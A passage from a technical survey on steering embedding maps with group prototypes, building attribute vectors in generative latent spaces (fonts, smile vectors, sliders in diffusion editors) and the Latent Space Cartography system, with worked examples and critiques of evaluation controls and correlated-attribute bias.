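The program first rescales all embeddings to length 1. For each group k, it averages the embeddings of the user's examples to get a *seed centroid*, and it embeds the written description with the same encoder. It combines the two into a prototype:

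p_k = normalise(γ × seed centroid + (1 − γ) × description embedding).

"Normalise" means rescale to length 1, and γ defaults to 0.5. The centroid represents the user's examples, while the description can also cover documents that express the same idea in different words.

The program then computes the cosine similarity s between each item and each prototype. A similarity of 0.50 may be high for one group and low for another, so every group gets its own threshold b. This is the midpoint between the average similarity of the group's own examples to its prototype and that of the other groups' examples. If these averages are 0.60 and 0.30, b is 0.45. The item's weight for the group is

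w = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(s − b))),

a *sigmoid* curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the threshold. The sharpness τ is 20 by default. An item with s = 0.50 is slightly above the threshold of 0.45, so the exponent is −1 and the weight is 0.73.

If an item's highest weight is below 0.20, the program *abstains* and leaves the item unchanged. With a threshold of 0.45, this happens when the similarity is below about 0.38. For other items, the program keeps every group whose weight is at least 85% of the highest. If the highest weight is 0.73, a second group with a weight of 0.65 would stay, because 0.65/0.73 is 0.89, but one with a weight of 0.50 would drop out. The target m is the weighted average of the remaining prototypes, rescaled to length 1.

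Finally, the program moves the item's embedding z towards the target:

z′ = normalise((1 − λ)z + λm), with λ = α × highest weight.

The strength α is 0.9 by default, so for the item in the example, λ is 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66. Clear members of a group move much further than doubtful ones. If the item belongs to only one group, its similarity to that group's prototype rises from 0.50 to 0.94. The program then maps the updated embeddings using the same projection method and settings as before.

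### The test on COVID-19 articles

Liu and colleagues compared this method with their earlier one on about 5,000 articles from LitCovid, a collection of research on COVID-19. The articles were split equally among four categories: case reports, diagnosis, prevention and treatment. The program simulated an analyst by drawing five articles at random from each true category, and it repeated the test with three different draws. The table gives the means and standard deviations, and the silhouette is again doubled.

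| Method | Silhouette gain | Neighbourhood gain | Articles in the correct group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per article | 0.259 ± 0.015 | 0.071 ± 0.003 | 80% |
| Prototypes from examples and descriptions | 0.302 ± 0.070 | 0.023 ± 0.006 | 70% |
| Prototypes from examples only | 0.248 ± 0.033 | 0.010 ± 0.012 | 64% |
| Prototypes from descriptions only | 0.190 ± 0.035 | 0.003 ± 0.004 | 71% |

The last column counts unassigned articles as errors. Of the articles each method assigned, 90% were in the correct group with one call per article and 79% with the combined prototypes.

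The two methods differ most in cost. One run took 5,001 calls and cost $32.35 with the earlier method, but took one call and cost $0.025 with prototypes. At the same rate, the earlier method would cost about $6,500 for a million articles, while the prototype method would still cost no more than $0.025.

The silhouette gains of 0.302 and 0.259 are too close to show that either method separates the categories better, given only three draws and a standard deviation of 0.070. Liu and colleagues call the gains comparable. They set the earlier method's blend to 0.49 to match the new method's average strength. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, but the earlier method separated the conference papers better at 0.75 than at 0.50, so it might have scored higher here with a stronger blend.

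The earlier method, with one call per article, was clearly better at arranging neighbours. On the map without steering, an average of 7.8 of an article's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its category. The earlier method raised this to 8.5, while prototypes raised it to only 8.0. Prototypes pull all the articles in a group towards the same point, whereas individual texts keep some of the differences between them. Prototypes therefore suit a quick overview, but individual texts are better for comparing similar articles within a group.

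Liu and colleagues note that the correct category was among the two highest-weighted for 94% of the assigned articles, and infer that most errors came from confusing related groups. With four categories, however, picking two at random would include the correct category half the time. Some of the errors may also be defensible, because the test counted only one category as correct for each article. According to *LitMC-BERT*, a study of automatic labelling for LitCovid, over 20% of the articles in the full collection have more than one topic.

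Random examples probably also make the task easier than it would be in practice, because they tend to represent the whole category. A real analyst might pick five similar articles from one part of the map. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real groups may be noisier and less representative.

They also tried prototypes on 2,583 photographs of people performing twelve actions. The doubled silhouette rose by 0.20, and 70% of the photographs that weren't examples ended up in the correct group. Waving and brushing teeth formed distinct regions, but texting and pouring liquid remained partly mixed.

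### Why steering separates groups by construction

All these methods move items towards something that the members of a group share, so they tend to separate the groups whether or not the encoder distinguished them. In the method of Oliveira and colleagues, this follows from the formula. Two items with the same answer have the same y, so with a = 0.5,

x₁′ − x₂′ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂).

Averaging each item's embedding x with its answer's embedding y halves the distance between items with the same answer. For items with different answers, half the difference between the answer embeddings is added to half the difference between the item embeddings. If the answers are unrelated to the data, the average squared distance between such items is 0.25(‖x₁ − x₂‖² + ‖y₁ − y₂‖²). Suppose the squared distance is 0.5 between any two items and 0.3 between the two answers. After averaging, it is 0.125 for items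 with the same answer and 0.20 for items with different answers. Assigning the answers by coin toss would therefore create two groups in data that had none.

Prototypes have a similar effect. Two documents might each have a similarity of 0.50 to the same prototype but only 0.25 to each other. With the default settings and the threshold of 0.45, the update raises their similarity to 0.89. They will probably be close together on the new map, although the encoder gave them quite different embeddings.

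A well-separated map is therefore not evidence that the encoder already represented the distinction. A language model that processes every document can even add a distinction that the encoder did not represent at all.

The LitCovid scores are less circular than the maps because they depend on the true categories, so putting articles in the wrong groups would lower them. With prototypes from examples alone, the program put 64% of the articles in the correct category, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even before steering, 78% of an article's neighbours on the map shared its category, compared with 25% for a random arrangement. The assignments and the original neighbourhoods are evidence that the encoder represented these categories to a considerable extent, but the wide gaps on the steered map are not.

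### A control with meaningless groups

A user could measure this effect by steering the map with meaningless groups. For LitCovid, the user would draw 40 articles at random and divide them into four groups of ten, regardless of topic. The program would get five articles from each group as examples, and the language model would describe the groups as usual. It would probably write a plausible description of each one.

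After steering, the user would compute the silhouette for the groups the program assigned the articles to, and do the same for a run with meaningful groups. If the two maps are about equally well separated, the separation is not evidence that the groups are meaningful. The five hidden articles from each group provide a second check. With meaningless groups, the program should put only about a quarter of them in the right group, even if the map looks well separated.

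Neither Oliveira and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report such a control. The random passages in the test on conference papers came from the papers themselves, and the groups were still real. That control shows that the content of the added text matters, but not what happens when the groups are arbitrary.

It isn't obvious how well the prototype method would do, because abstention offers some protection. Suppose any two documents have a similarity of 0.40, whatever their group. Each of five examples then has a similarity of 0.72 to their centroid, because it is part of the average, while any other document's similarity is 0.55. If the prototypes are made only from examples, the threshold is 0.64 and the other documents get a weight of 0.16, which is below 0.20, so they stay where they are.

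But by default, the description makes up half of the prototype. If every document has a similarity of 0.35 to the description, the two similarities become 0.62 and 0.52, which are closer together than before. The weight of the other documents therefore rises to 0.28, and the program moves them with a blend of 0.25. In a real collection, the similarities vary, and documents that happened to be closer to one of the meaningless prototypes would move further towards it.

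Researchers have run comparable controls on older methods that use labels to draw a map. PLS-DA, a relative of PCA popular in chemistry and biology, finds directions that vary together with the class labels. In *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020) applied it to random points with random labels. As they raised the ratio of features to points from 0.5 to 200, the two meaningless classes separated increasingly clearly on the plot, but the error rate on points left out of the fitting stayed between 0.48 and 0.53, no better than chance.

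UMAP can also take labels into account. In a discussion reproduced in Lightrun's *Supervised dimesion reduction overfitting*, a user ran it on 400 rows of random zeros and ones with random labels and got two separate clusters. One of UMAP's maintainers replied that the clusters stayed separate even at the lowest setting for label influence because the data had so little structure of their own.

Bevilacqua and Bro (2020), in *Can We Trust Score Plots?*, show that the same thing can happen with real data. They used blood samples from 838 women, half of whom developed cancer within five years. A variant of PLS-DA fitted to 240 of the samples separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the separation disappeared in the remaining samples. Bevilacqua and Bro recommend plotting each sample at a position computed by a model fitted without it.

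Researchers who study the internals of language models use a similar control for *probes*, small classifiers trained to detect a property in a model's vectors. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) also train the probe on random labels, with each word always getting the same label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. When they looked for parts of speech in two layers of the language model ELMo, accuracy was nearly the same for both layers, but selectivity differed greatly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, explains that low selectivity leaves it unclear whether the probe has found the property or exploited something irrelevant. Subtracting the silhouette gain for meaningless groups from the gain for real ones would give a comparable figure for steering.

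Liu and colleagues would probably reply that the objection is based on a misunderstanding of what the map is for. In their paper on grouped documents, they regard maps as "intent-dependent semantic workspaces", which may legitimately look different for different purposes, and write that they don't aim to recover a single correct organisation of the data.

This is a good answer for an analyst who wants to sort reviews by sentiment and read the negative ones together. If the sorting is accurate, the analyst doesn't need to know whether the encoder or the language model recognised the sentiment. But an engineer may want to know whether a search engine that uses the same encoder will distinguish complaints from praise. The search engine will use the original vectors, so the engineer needs to check the nearest neighbours among those vectors. A map steered by sentiment could give a false impression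 of how well the search will work.

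## Building an attribute vector from examples

A steered map only rearranges existing items, but with a generative model, a user can also make new items by adding an attribute vector to an item's embedding and decoding the sum.

### The font tool

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) demonstrates this with a font tool that runs in a web browser. The tool uses a variational autoencoder that James Wexler trained on more than 50,000 fonts from the open web. A picture of one letter has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, but the latent space has 40 dimensions, so 40 numbers can approximately describe a font.

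Suppose a user wants a slider for serifs, the small strokes at the ends of a letter's lines. The user drags five to ten sans-serif fonts into one box and five to ten serif fonts into another. The tool then subtracts one group's centroid from the other's, as the Embedding Projector does for a custom axis:

v = mean(serif fonts) − mean(sans-serif fonts).

This is the *difference of means*, and here it serves as an attribute vector. To change a font with the latent vector z, the tool computes

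z′ = z + αv

and decodes z′ back into letters. The slider sets α. Positive values add serifs and negative values remove them. Carter and Nielsen made the tool's sliders for boldness, italics and width in the same way. Nobody had to program what "bold" means, and users can define attributes that the tool's makers never thought of.

The technique comes from Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*. They combined a VAE with a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, in which one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones. They trained it on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, but did not use the labels in training. They then encoded the photographs and computed a difference of means for each attribute. When they added the vector for bangs to a face,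 the new hair matched the colour and texture of the person's own.

The font tool also makes subtle adjustments when it thickens a letter. In a capital "A", it moves the crossbar down and thickens the inside of the letter more slowly than the outside. This keeps the enclosed space at the top open, whereas thickening every line by a few pixels would soon fill it. The tool also keeps the letter's height roughly constant. Professional designers make the same adjustments, and the model learned them from their fonts.

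At the bold end of the slider, however, the edges become rough and the serifs start to disappear. Many of the model's fonts also lack the tail of the capital "Q". Carter and Nielsen expect a better generative model to reduce the rough edges and keep the serifs. But the serifs may instead be disappearing because the bold examples included fewer serif fonts than the non-bold ones. In that case, the bolding vector itself would point partly away from serifs, and a better model wouldn't help.

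With so few examples, such an imbalance can easily arise by chance. Suppose half of all fonts have serifs, and a user picks five bold and five non-bold fonts without paying attention to serifs. The two groups will contain different numbers of serif fonts about three times out of four.

Bret Victor read a draft of the essay and objected to its larger claim that such tools augment human intelligence. In his email, *Re: using AI to augment human intelligence* (2017), he asked whether the user learns the principle of preserving enclosed space or only gets a bolder font. Carter and Nielsen acknowledge in the published essay that the principle is only implicit in the model. A user might discover it by watching the "A" while moving the slider, but nothing in the tool points it out.

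### Adding without changing the length

In the font model, all latent vectors have the same length, so they lie on the surface of a sphere. Adding an attribute vector to a font's latent vector would move the font off this surface, to a point where the decoder was not trained. Suppose the common length is 5, a font is at (3, 4) and the bolding vector is (1, 0). Their sum, (4, 4), has a length of 5.66. One remedy is to rescale the sum to length 5, which gives (3.54, 3.54).

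After this correction, the same slider setting no longer moves every font by the same amount. For example, a font at (5, 0) already points in the direction of the bolding vector, (1, 0). Adding the vector gives (6, 0), and rescaling returns the font to (5, 0), so it doesn't change.

Length also matters in models without such a strict rule, as White (2016) explains in *Sampling Generative Networks*. If the latent vectors come from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, almost all of them have a length close to 10. Two random ones are nearly at right angles, so the midpoint of the straight line between them has a length of only about 7. Hardly any vectors from the distribution are that short. White therefore recommends moving along an arc, using a formula from computer animation:

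slerp(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) a + sin(tθ) b] / sin θ,

where θ is the angle between a and b, and t runs from 0 to 1. Halfway along a right angle, both vectors get a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the length stays at 10. In White's examples, images from the middle of a straight line look weak, while those from the arc don't.

### The smile vector

White also built a smile vector from CelebA and used it in an online service that added smiles to pictures or removed them. Removing a smile also made the face look more masculine, and adding one made it look more feminine, because of an imbalance in the CelebA photographs.

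| Share of all photographs | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 31% | 17% |
| Not smiling | 27% | 25% |

In this collection, 53% of the women smile but only 40% of the men. The average smiling face is therefore more feminine than the average unsmiling one, and the difference between the two means includes gender as well as smiling.

A small example shows how this works. Give each face two coordinates, (smile, feminine), so that a smiling woman is at (1, 1) and an unsmiling man at (0, 0). If three women and one man are smiling, their average is (1, 0.75). If one woman and three men aren't smiling, their average is (0, 0.25). The smile vector is

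(1, 0.75) − (0, 0.25) = (1, 0.5).

Adding the vector to the unsmiling man gives him a full smile and also moves him halfway towards the women. If each group instead has two women and two men, the averages are (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), and the vector is (1, 0), which changes only the smile.

In this simple model, the unwanted part equals the share of women among smiling faces minus their share among non-smiling faces. For CelebA, that is 65% − 52%, or about 0.13 of the full step from male to female. The slider multiplies this along with the smile, so at α = 3 it reaches 0.38.

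Larsen and colleagues had already warned that the method would have problems with closely correlated attributes, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. They had also noticed that their vector for "male" tended to add a moustache.

### Balancing, and what it can't fix

To remove the bias, White copied photographs until women and men had equal weight within both the smiling and the unsmiling group. The result is the same as computing one smile vector from women only and another from men only, then averaging the two. Neither vector contains a difference between the sexes, so their average doesn't either.

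White used the same method to separate smiling from having an open mouth. In CelebA, 75% of the smiling faces have an open mouth, compared with 23% of the others. The correlation also exists outside the dataset, since people often open their mouths when they smile. With two balanced vectors, a user can widen a smile while keeping the lips closed, but some users might find the result less natural.

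Balancing works less well with few examples. In the example with eight faces, the only smiling man would have to appear three times to match the three smiling women, making him half of the smiling group instead of a quarter. If he wore glasses, the balanced vector would add glasses more strongly than the original vector did.

The user must also know about the unwanted attribute and have labels for it. White built a vector for blur to sharpen the soft images that VAEs tend to produce. Subtracting it sharpened the images but also made them brighter, probably because the people who labelled CelebA were more likely to call dark photographs blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so White could not balance the groups. Even with labels for everything, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, and a balanced set needs examples of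 each combination with and without the attribute of interest.

### Other ways to find a direction

White solved the blur problem with *matched pairs*. He took a large set of photographs, blurred a copy of each with a filter, encoded both sets and subtracted the averages. This gives the same vector as averaging the differences within pairs. Because each photograph appears once on each side, attributes that the filter doesn't change, such as brightness and sex, cancel out, even if nobody thought to control for them.

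For fonts, the regular and bold versions of the same typeface would make good pairs. Each typeface would contribute to both averages, so the bold examples could not include more sans-serif fonts than the regular ones. But for many attributes, such as age or sex, it is hard to find or make pairs of photographs that differ only in that attribute.

Pairs are easy to produce when the items are texts. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) gives an image generator pairs of prompts, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", and averages the differences between the generator's internal activations. It can then add the resulting vector to introduce the style or subtract it to suppress something unwanted. In a test on 4,703 prompts designed to produce inappropriate images, a vector built from 135 prompt pairs reduced the number of nude body parts that a detector found in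 the images from 612 to 105.

A *linear classifier* can also produce an attribute vector. It fits a flat boundary that separates the examples with the attribute from those without it. The attribute vector is the boundary's *normal*, the direction at right angles to it. In the example with eight faces, a classifier that maximizes the gap between the groups puts the boundary halfway between the smiling and unsmiling faces. Its normal is (1, 0) even though the groups are unbalanced.

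Attributes of real faces are harder to separate. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) generated 500,000 faces with a GAN and used another network to score them for attributes such as age. The classifier was then fitted to the latent vectors of faces with very high and very low scores. Moving a face along the normal for age made it look older, but also tended to make it look male. Age, sex and glasses were correlated in the training photographs, and the normals for these attributes were correlated in a similar way. One likely reason is that a classifier can use sex as a clue to age when the other signs are ambiguous.

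Shen and colleagues corrected the age direction by subtracting the part that lies along the sex direction, as Parallax's NOT operator does for words. If (0, 1) is the direction for "feminine", the same correction changes the contaminated smile vector (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) − 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1, 0). Like balancing, this works only for an attribute that the user has identified.

Changing one attribute can affect another even when their directions are at right angles. In one latent space of the image generator StyleGAN, the normals were almost perpendicular from the start, so there was hardly anything to subtract, yet ageing a face still affected its glasses. In the older GAN, adding glasses made people look much older, but making them older hardly affected their glasses. The angle between the two directions can't explain this difference, because it is the same whichever one the user moves along.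 To find such side effects, a user has to look at the decoded images, or score them as Shen and colleagues did.

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) needs no examples. It draws random latent vectors, runs PCA on them and gives the user a slider for each principal component. The user moves a slider, watches the image change and names the direction. This can turn up controls that nobody would have thought to ask for, but users can't request a particular attribute.

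A principal component also doesn't always match a single human concept. One component both turned the head and changed the person's sex, but applying it only to StyleGAN's first three layers left a fairly pure rotation. Other concepts remained mixed. For example, making a car sportier also put it on an open road, probably because advertisements show sports cars there. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, report better separation when they replace PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions.

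### Interactive GANs

Users can also draw the change they want. In the *interactive GANs* of Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold*, a user might scribble in black on a picture of a red shoe. The program then searches for a latent vector whose image fits the scribble. Many vectors may do so, and the program prefers one close to the current vector z₀ so that the rest of the shoe changes little. It minimises

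Σ ‖f(G(z)) − c‖² + λ‖z − z₀‖²,

where G(z) is the generated image, f(G(z)) is the property the user has edited (for example, the colour under the scribble) and c is the value the user wants. The sum covers all the user's edits, and λ sets how strongly the program resists moving away from z₀.

Suppose every point with a first coordinate of 4 fits the scribble, and the current point is (0, 3). The nearest point that fits is (4, 3). With λ = 0.25, the program stops at (3.2, 3), which fits the scribble less well but is closer to (0, 3). Each step of the search takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, so the image changes while the user draws.

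The program computes a new displacement for each image, whereas an attribute vector applies the same one to every image. Carter and Nielsen doubted that one constant vector could make every font bold, and interactive GANs don't depend on that assumption. But the search doesn't produce a vector that the user can reuse on other shoes, and an attribute like "elegant" is hard to express by scribbling.

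Drawing also has side effects. Carter and Nielsen point out that filling in the sole makes the whole shoe narrower and sleeker. The GAN has learned which shapes and soles tend to go together, just as the face models learned to associate smiling with women. A designer may find this change helpful, unless they wanted a wide shoe.

The search is also limited to images that the GAN can produce, which keeps the results fairly realistic. But to edit a user's own photograph, the program first has to find a latent vector that reproduces it, and the reproduction loses detail. Zhu and colleagues therefore edit the reproduction, then transfer the changes in shape and colour to the original.

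### Sliders in image editors up to 2026

Most image generators now use *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a text prompt. It is hard to specify precisely in a prompt how old a person should look, and changing a single word can alter the whole picture. In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) brought back the slider by learning a direction in the model's weights instead of its latent space. They train a small correction ΔW and run the model with the weights W + αΔW, where the slider sets α. Users define the attribute with opposing prompts or pairs of before-and-after images. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) uses a related idea to turn a scene's lights on or off, depending on the sign of α.

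Concept Sliders have the same problem with correlated attributes as the smile vector. Gandikota and colleagues found that a slider trained on a single pair of prompts sometimes changed other attributes too. For an age slider, they contrast old and young within each of several named races. This is a form of balancing, so it also requires someone to identify race as a correlated attribute beforehand.

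Newer editors accept a written instruction, such as "make her hair curlier", instead of examples. *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) adds one number that controls the strength of the edit. *SliderEdit* (2025) gives each part of a longer instruction its own slider. Commercial software is also moving towards instructions. Adobe added an AI-assisted editor to Photoshop in August 2026. In *Adobe seems to be fully embracing AI prompt-based editing in Photoshop*, John (2026) describes this as a further move towards editing by prompt.

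Carter and Nielsen predicted in 2017 that better methods would replace attribute vectors within a few years, while interfaces like their sliders would remain. The sliders have remained, but researchers also still use the difference of means. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) applies it to the part of an image generator that embeds the prompt. A language model writes pairs such as "a portrait of a sad person" and "a portrait of a happy person". The program averages the embeddings of the relevant words on each side, subtracts one average from the other, and adds a multiple of the result to the embeddings of selected words in the user's prompt.

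They show that carelessly chosen examples still contaminate the vector with other attributes. If the prompts contrast young women with old men, the age slider also changes the person's sex. They therefore instruct the language model to write balanced pairs, which is much easier than finding balanced photographs, although the model still has to identify which attributes need balancing.

The program also sets the slider's range, which users of earlier tools had to find by trial and error. It generates about 14 images at different strengths, shifts the slider's stops until neighbouring images differ by similar amounts, and discards stops where the image has changed too little or too much. This takes about 26 seconds per prompt. Adjusting the range doesn't help if the generator can't produce one end of the scale. Ekin and Gandelsman could not steer from five fingers to six because their generator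 produced five even when prompted for six.

Researchers disagree on how well this simple method compares with trained sliders. In Ekin and Gandelsman's tests, it produced weaker edits than SliderEdit, scoring 0.63 against 0.75, but the changes were somewhat smoother. In *SliderEdit++*, Zarei, Nag and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods on 285 edits, and TextSteer, apparently their name for this method, came last. Two AI models judged whether each image showed the edit more strongly than the one before it, and TextSteer's images did so in only about half the comparisons. Both teams designed their own measures, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

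Zarei and colleagues also found that existing sliders often jump, for example from one hair colour to another between two neighbouring positions. To prevent these jumps, their method trains the model to make the output halfway between two slider positions match the average of the outputs at those positions. When there are several sliders, the training also pushes their effects towards right angles. The resulting sliders were smoother and interfered less with one another than those of the original SliderEdit. But Zarei and colleagues caution that their measure of interference is not fully reliable, because the models it relies on often fail to detect small changes in an image.

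## The Latent Space Cartography system

In *Latent Space Cartography*, Liu and colleagues present a system of the same name that lets users build an attribute vector, test it and compare it with others. Testing is needed because a slider built from a handful of examples may not work on other items. Carter and Nielsen's essay on the font tool directly inspired the system, which handles both word embeddings and generative models. It is intended for people who can analyse data but don't necessarily develop machine-learning tools.

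### What researchers do with latent spaces

Before designing the system, Liu, Jun, Li and Heer searched a preprint archive for papers on the relevant algorithms and analysed a sample of 78. Of these, 44 came from machine learning, artificial intelligence and computer vision, 27 from language processing, and 7 from sciences such as astronomy and biology. The table lists the six most common tasks and the number of papers that included each, with a dash where the survey gives no count.

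| Task | Generative models (54 papers) | Word embeddings (24 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Showing examples of the model's output | 31 | – |
| Decoding a series of points between two items | 18 | – |
| Examining nearest neighbours | 6 | 10 |
| Adding and subtracting attribute vectors | 3 | 10 |
| Comparing similarities with human ratings | – | 13 |
| Drawing a map of the items | 20 | 7 |

Attribute arithmetic appeared in 42% of the papers on word embeddings but in fewer than 6% of those on generative models. One likely reason is that word embedding researchers have ready-made lists of analogies to test, while the makers of a new image model must first collect examples of each attribute.

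The survey also found that papers rarely showed where in the space an experiment took place, so readers couldn't tell whether an attribute vector worked everywhere or only near the examples. Researchers routinely represented an attribute by a straight arrow without checking how well the data supported it. The system therefore adds a view of the surrounding items to most tasks, a test of each attribute vector's consistency, and ways to compare several vectors.

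### From choosing a model to testing a direction

A session starts with a summary page for choosing between models. For generative models, it shows the *validation loss*, which is the error on items kept out of training, and the distribution of the data along the coordinates, which can reveal any that the model doesn't use. For word embeddings, the page shows scores on standard tests of similarity and analogy. Once the user chooses a model, the system draws a map of its items, by default with t-SNE.

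The user then collects examples of two opposites. They can search the labels, for instance for all Apple emojis with "woman" in their names, or select groups on the map, which is riskier because t-SNE can produce false clusters. The attribute vector runs from one group's centroid to the other's.

Next, the system redraws the items with the attribute vector as the horizontal axis. Let v be the attribute vector rescaled to length 1, and m the centroid of all the items. The horizontal coordinate of an item x is

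h = v · (x − m).

Removing this part of the item leaves a remainder,

r = (x − m) − hv.

The system runs PCA on the remainders of all the items and uses the first principal component, u, as the vertical axis. Each item's vertical coordinate is u · r.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an item lies at (2, 1, 3) relative to the centroid. Then h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the remainder is (2, 1, 3) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3). If the remainders vary most along u = (0, 0, 1), the item appears at (2, 3) on the plot.

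Every remainder is perpendicular to v, so u is too, and the two axes are perpendicular both in the embedding space and on the screen. In InterAxis and Parallax, users choose both axes freely, so the axes need not be perpendicular in the embedding space. For example, the axes a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) are 53° apart, but a plot that puts every item x at (a · x, b · x) shows a at (1, 0.6) and b at (0.6, 1), only 28° apart. A round cloud of items with no structure would stretch along the diagonal, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two coordinates. A user might conclude that the two attributes are correlated in the data, when the correlation comes only from the angle between the axes.

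The automatic vertical axis doesn't represent anything the user chose, but the user can replace it with a column of the data, such as the platform an emoji comes from, to see how each platform's emojis are distributed along the attribute.

With a generative model, the system also decodes points at equal steps along the attribute vector and shows the nearest training item beside each result. Researchers treat abrupt changes between these results as a sign that the model has memorised its training data. The user can then add the vector to any other item, and the system draws the resulting arrow on the plot. This helps show whether the vector works only for items close to the original examples. For words, it lists the nearest neighbours before and after the addition.

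The code is public, but Liu and colleagues last updated it in August 2019 and supported only macOS. A 2025 student project at TU Wien rebuilt the system with current software. Users of the original had to prepare their data by hand and run separate scripts. In the new version, they can import text embeddings, train models and change settings such as t-SNE's perplexity from a web page. *LatentFlow* (2026), which presents a tool for models of molecules, still cites the original system as a way to explore a latent space through user-defined directions.

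### How well the pairs agree

An attribute vector is an average, so it can be computed even when the individual examples differ in unrelated ways. To show how much they vary, the system draws *convex hulls* on the plot, each the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around a set of points. One hull encloses the examples of the first concept, another encloses those of the second, and a grey hull encloses all possible pairs between them. A narrow grey hull suggests that the pairs point in similar directions.

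The hulls are easy to understand but crude. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the hulls depend on the projection, and a pair that looks parallel to the attribute vector may diverge from it in the dimensions the plot omits. A single unusual example can also enlarge a hull considerably, and adding more examples can never shrink it.

The system therefore also measures *pair alignment* in the full space. Each pair has an offset, which is the vector of its second item minus that of its first. The program computes the cosine similarity between the offsets of different pairs and draws a histogram of the results. It then does the same for a large number of pairs of random items. The distance between the two histograms is *Cohen's d*:

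d = (mean cosine of the attribute's pairs − mean cosine of the random pairs) / s,

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the two sets. If the means are 0.30 and 0, and the standard deviations 0.15 and 0.10, then s is 0.13 and d is 2.4, so the histograms hardly overlap.

Liu and colleagues divide by s to compare spaces of different sizes. Cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√n in n dimensions, which is 0.50 for 4 dimensions and 0.18 for 32. An average cosine of 0.30 is therefore unremarkable in 4 dimensions but unusual in 32. A higher d in a larger space may mean only that the same degree of alignment is less likely to occur by chance, not that the pairs are more nearly parallel.

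Random pairs are a weak baseline, however, because an item can appear in more than one of the attribute's pairs. Two groups of ten examples give 100 possible pairs, and each pair shares an example with 18 of the other 99. Offsets that share an endpoint are correlated even if the groups don't reflect a real attribute. In a high-dimensional space, three random items form a nearly equilateral triangle, so two offsets that start from the same item meet at about 60°, which is a cosine of 0.5.

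Liu and colleagues say the histogram covers the pairs that define the attribute vector. If these are all possible pairs, as they are for the grey hull, meaningless groups would get the following scores.

| Examples in each group | Comparisons that share an example | Average cosine for meaningless groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.01 |

Pairs drawn at random from thousands of items rarely share an example, so their average is close to 0. In a 32-dimensional space, two meaningless groups of ten would therefore have a d of about 0.4, and two groups of five about 0.7. The problem almost disappears with large groups, but it remains for a user who drags only a few examples into two boxes.

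Shuffling the group labels gives a stricter comparison. With ten smiling and ten unsmiling faces, the program would randomly divide all 20 into two groups of ten and compute the average cosine between offsets as before. After 1,000 repetitions, the user could see how often random groups score as high as the real ones. Every repetition uses the same faces and has the same number of shared endpoints, so neither can explain a difference between the real and random scores. The test needs more than a few examples. Ten faces can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even if the real split scores highest, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/126, or 0.8%.

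Even an attribute vector that passes this test may fail on new items, because alignment between all possible pairs mainly measures how far apart the groups are. Let D be the distance between the two centroids, and s the typical distance of an example from its own centroid, taken to be the same in both groups. In many dimensions, the cosine between two offsets with no example in common is then about

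D² / (D² + 2s²).

The cosine is 0.33 when D equals s and 0.67 when D is twice s. The formula doesn't depend on which item in one group corresponds to which in the other. A high score therefore shows that the groups lie in different regions, but not that the vector turns a particular man into the corresponding woman.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured this effect in word vectors, using 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. For factual relations such as country and capital, the average cosine between offsets was 0.198. When they mismatched the pairs within each relation, for example by matching countries with the wrong capitals, the average fell only to 0.170. For pairs of random words it was 0.000. A comparison with random pairs, like the one in Latent Space Cartography, would therefore score the wrong factual pairs almost as high as the right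 ones. For grammatical inflections such as singular and plural, mismatching lowered the average much more, from 0.295 to 0.111.

Shuffling the group labels would not reveal this problem, because countries and capitals are distinct groups. When items have natural partners, such as the emojis "Man Pilot" and "Woman Pilot", a user can compare the correct pairs with deliberately wrong ones, as Fournier and colleagues did. If the correct pairs are no more parallel than the wrong ones, the vector describes a difference between the groups as a whole and is little help in predicting how any one item should change.

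### Comparing several attribute vectors

A user can draw several attribute vectors on one map. Each vector appears as a straight arrow on a PCA map but may curve on a t-SNE or UMAP map. The system samples points along the vector in the full space, finds each point's position on the map, and joins the positions with a Catmull–Rom spline, the kind of smooth curve that dtour uses between its keyframes.

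UMAP can place new points on an existing map, but t-SNE can't. For t-SNE, the system finds the items nearest to each new point in the full space and averages their positions on the map, weighting each by the inverse of its distance. Suppose a point has two neighbours, at distances of 1 and 3, whose map positions are (0, 0) and (8, 4). The weights are 1 and 1/3, so the point goes to (2, 1). If the two neighbours are in separate clusters, this position may be in the empty space between them, where t-SNE would probably not have put any item. Bends in a path drawn through points placed this way come from the map and aren't evidence that the attribute itself changes direction.

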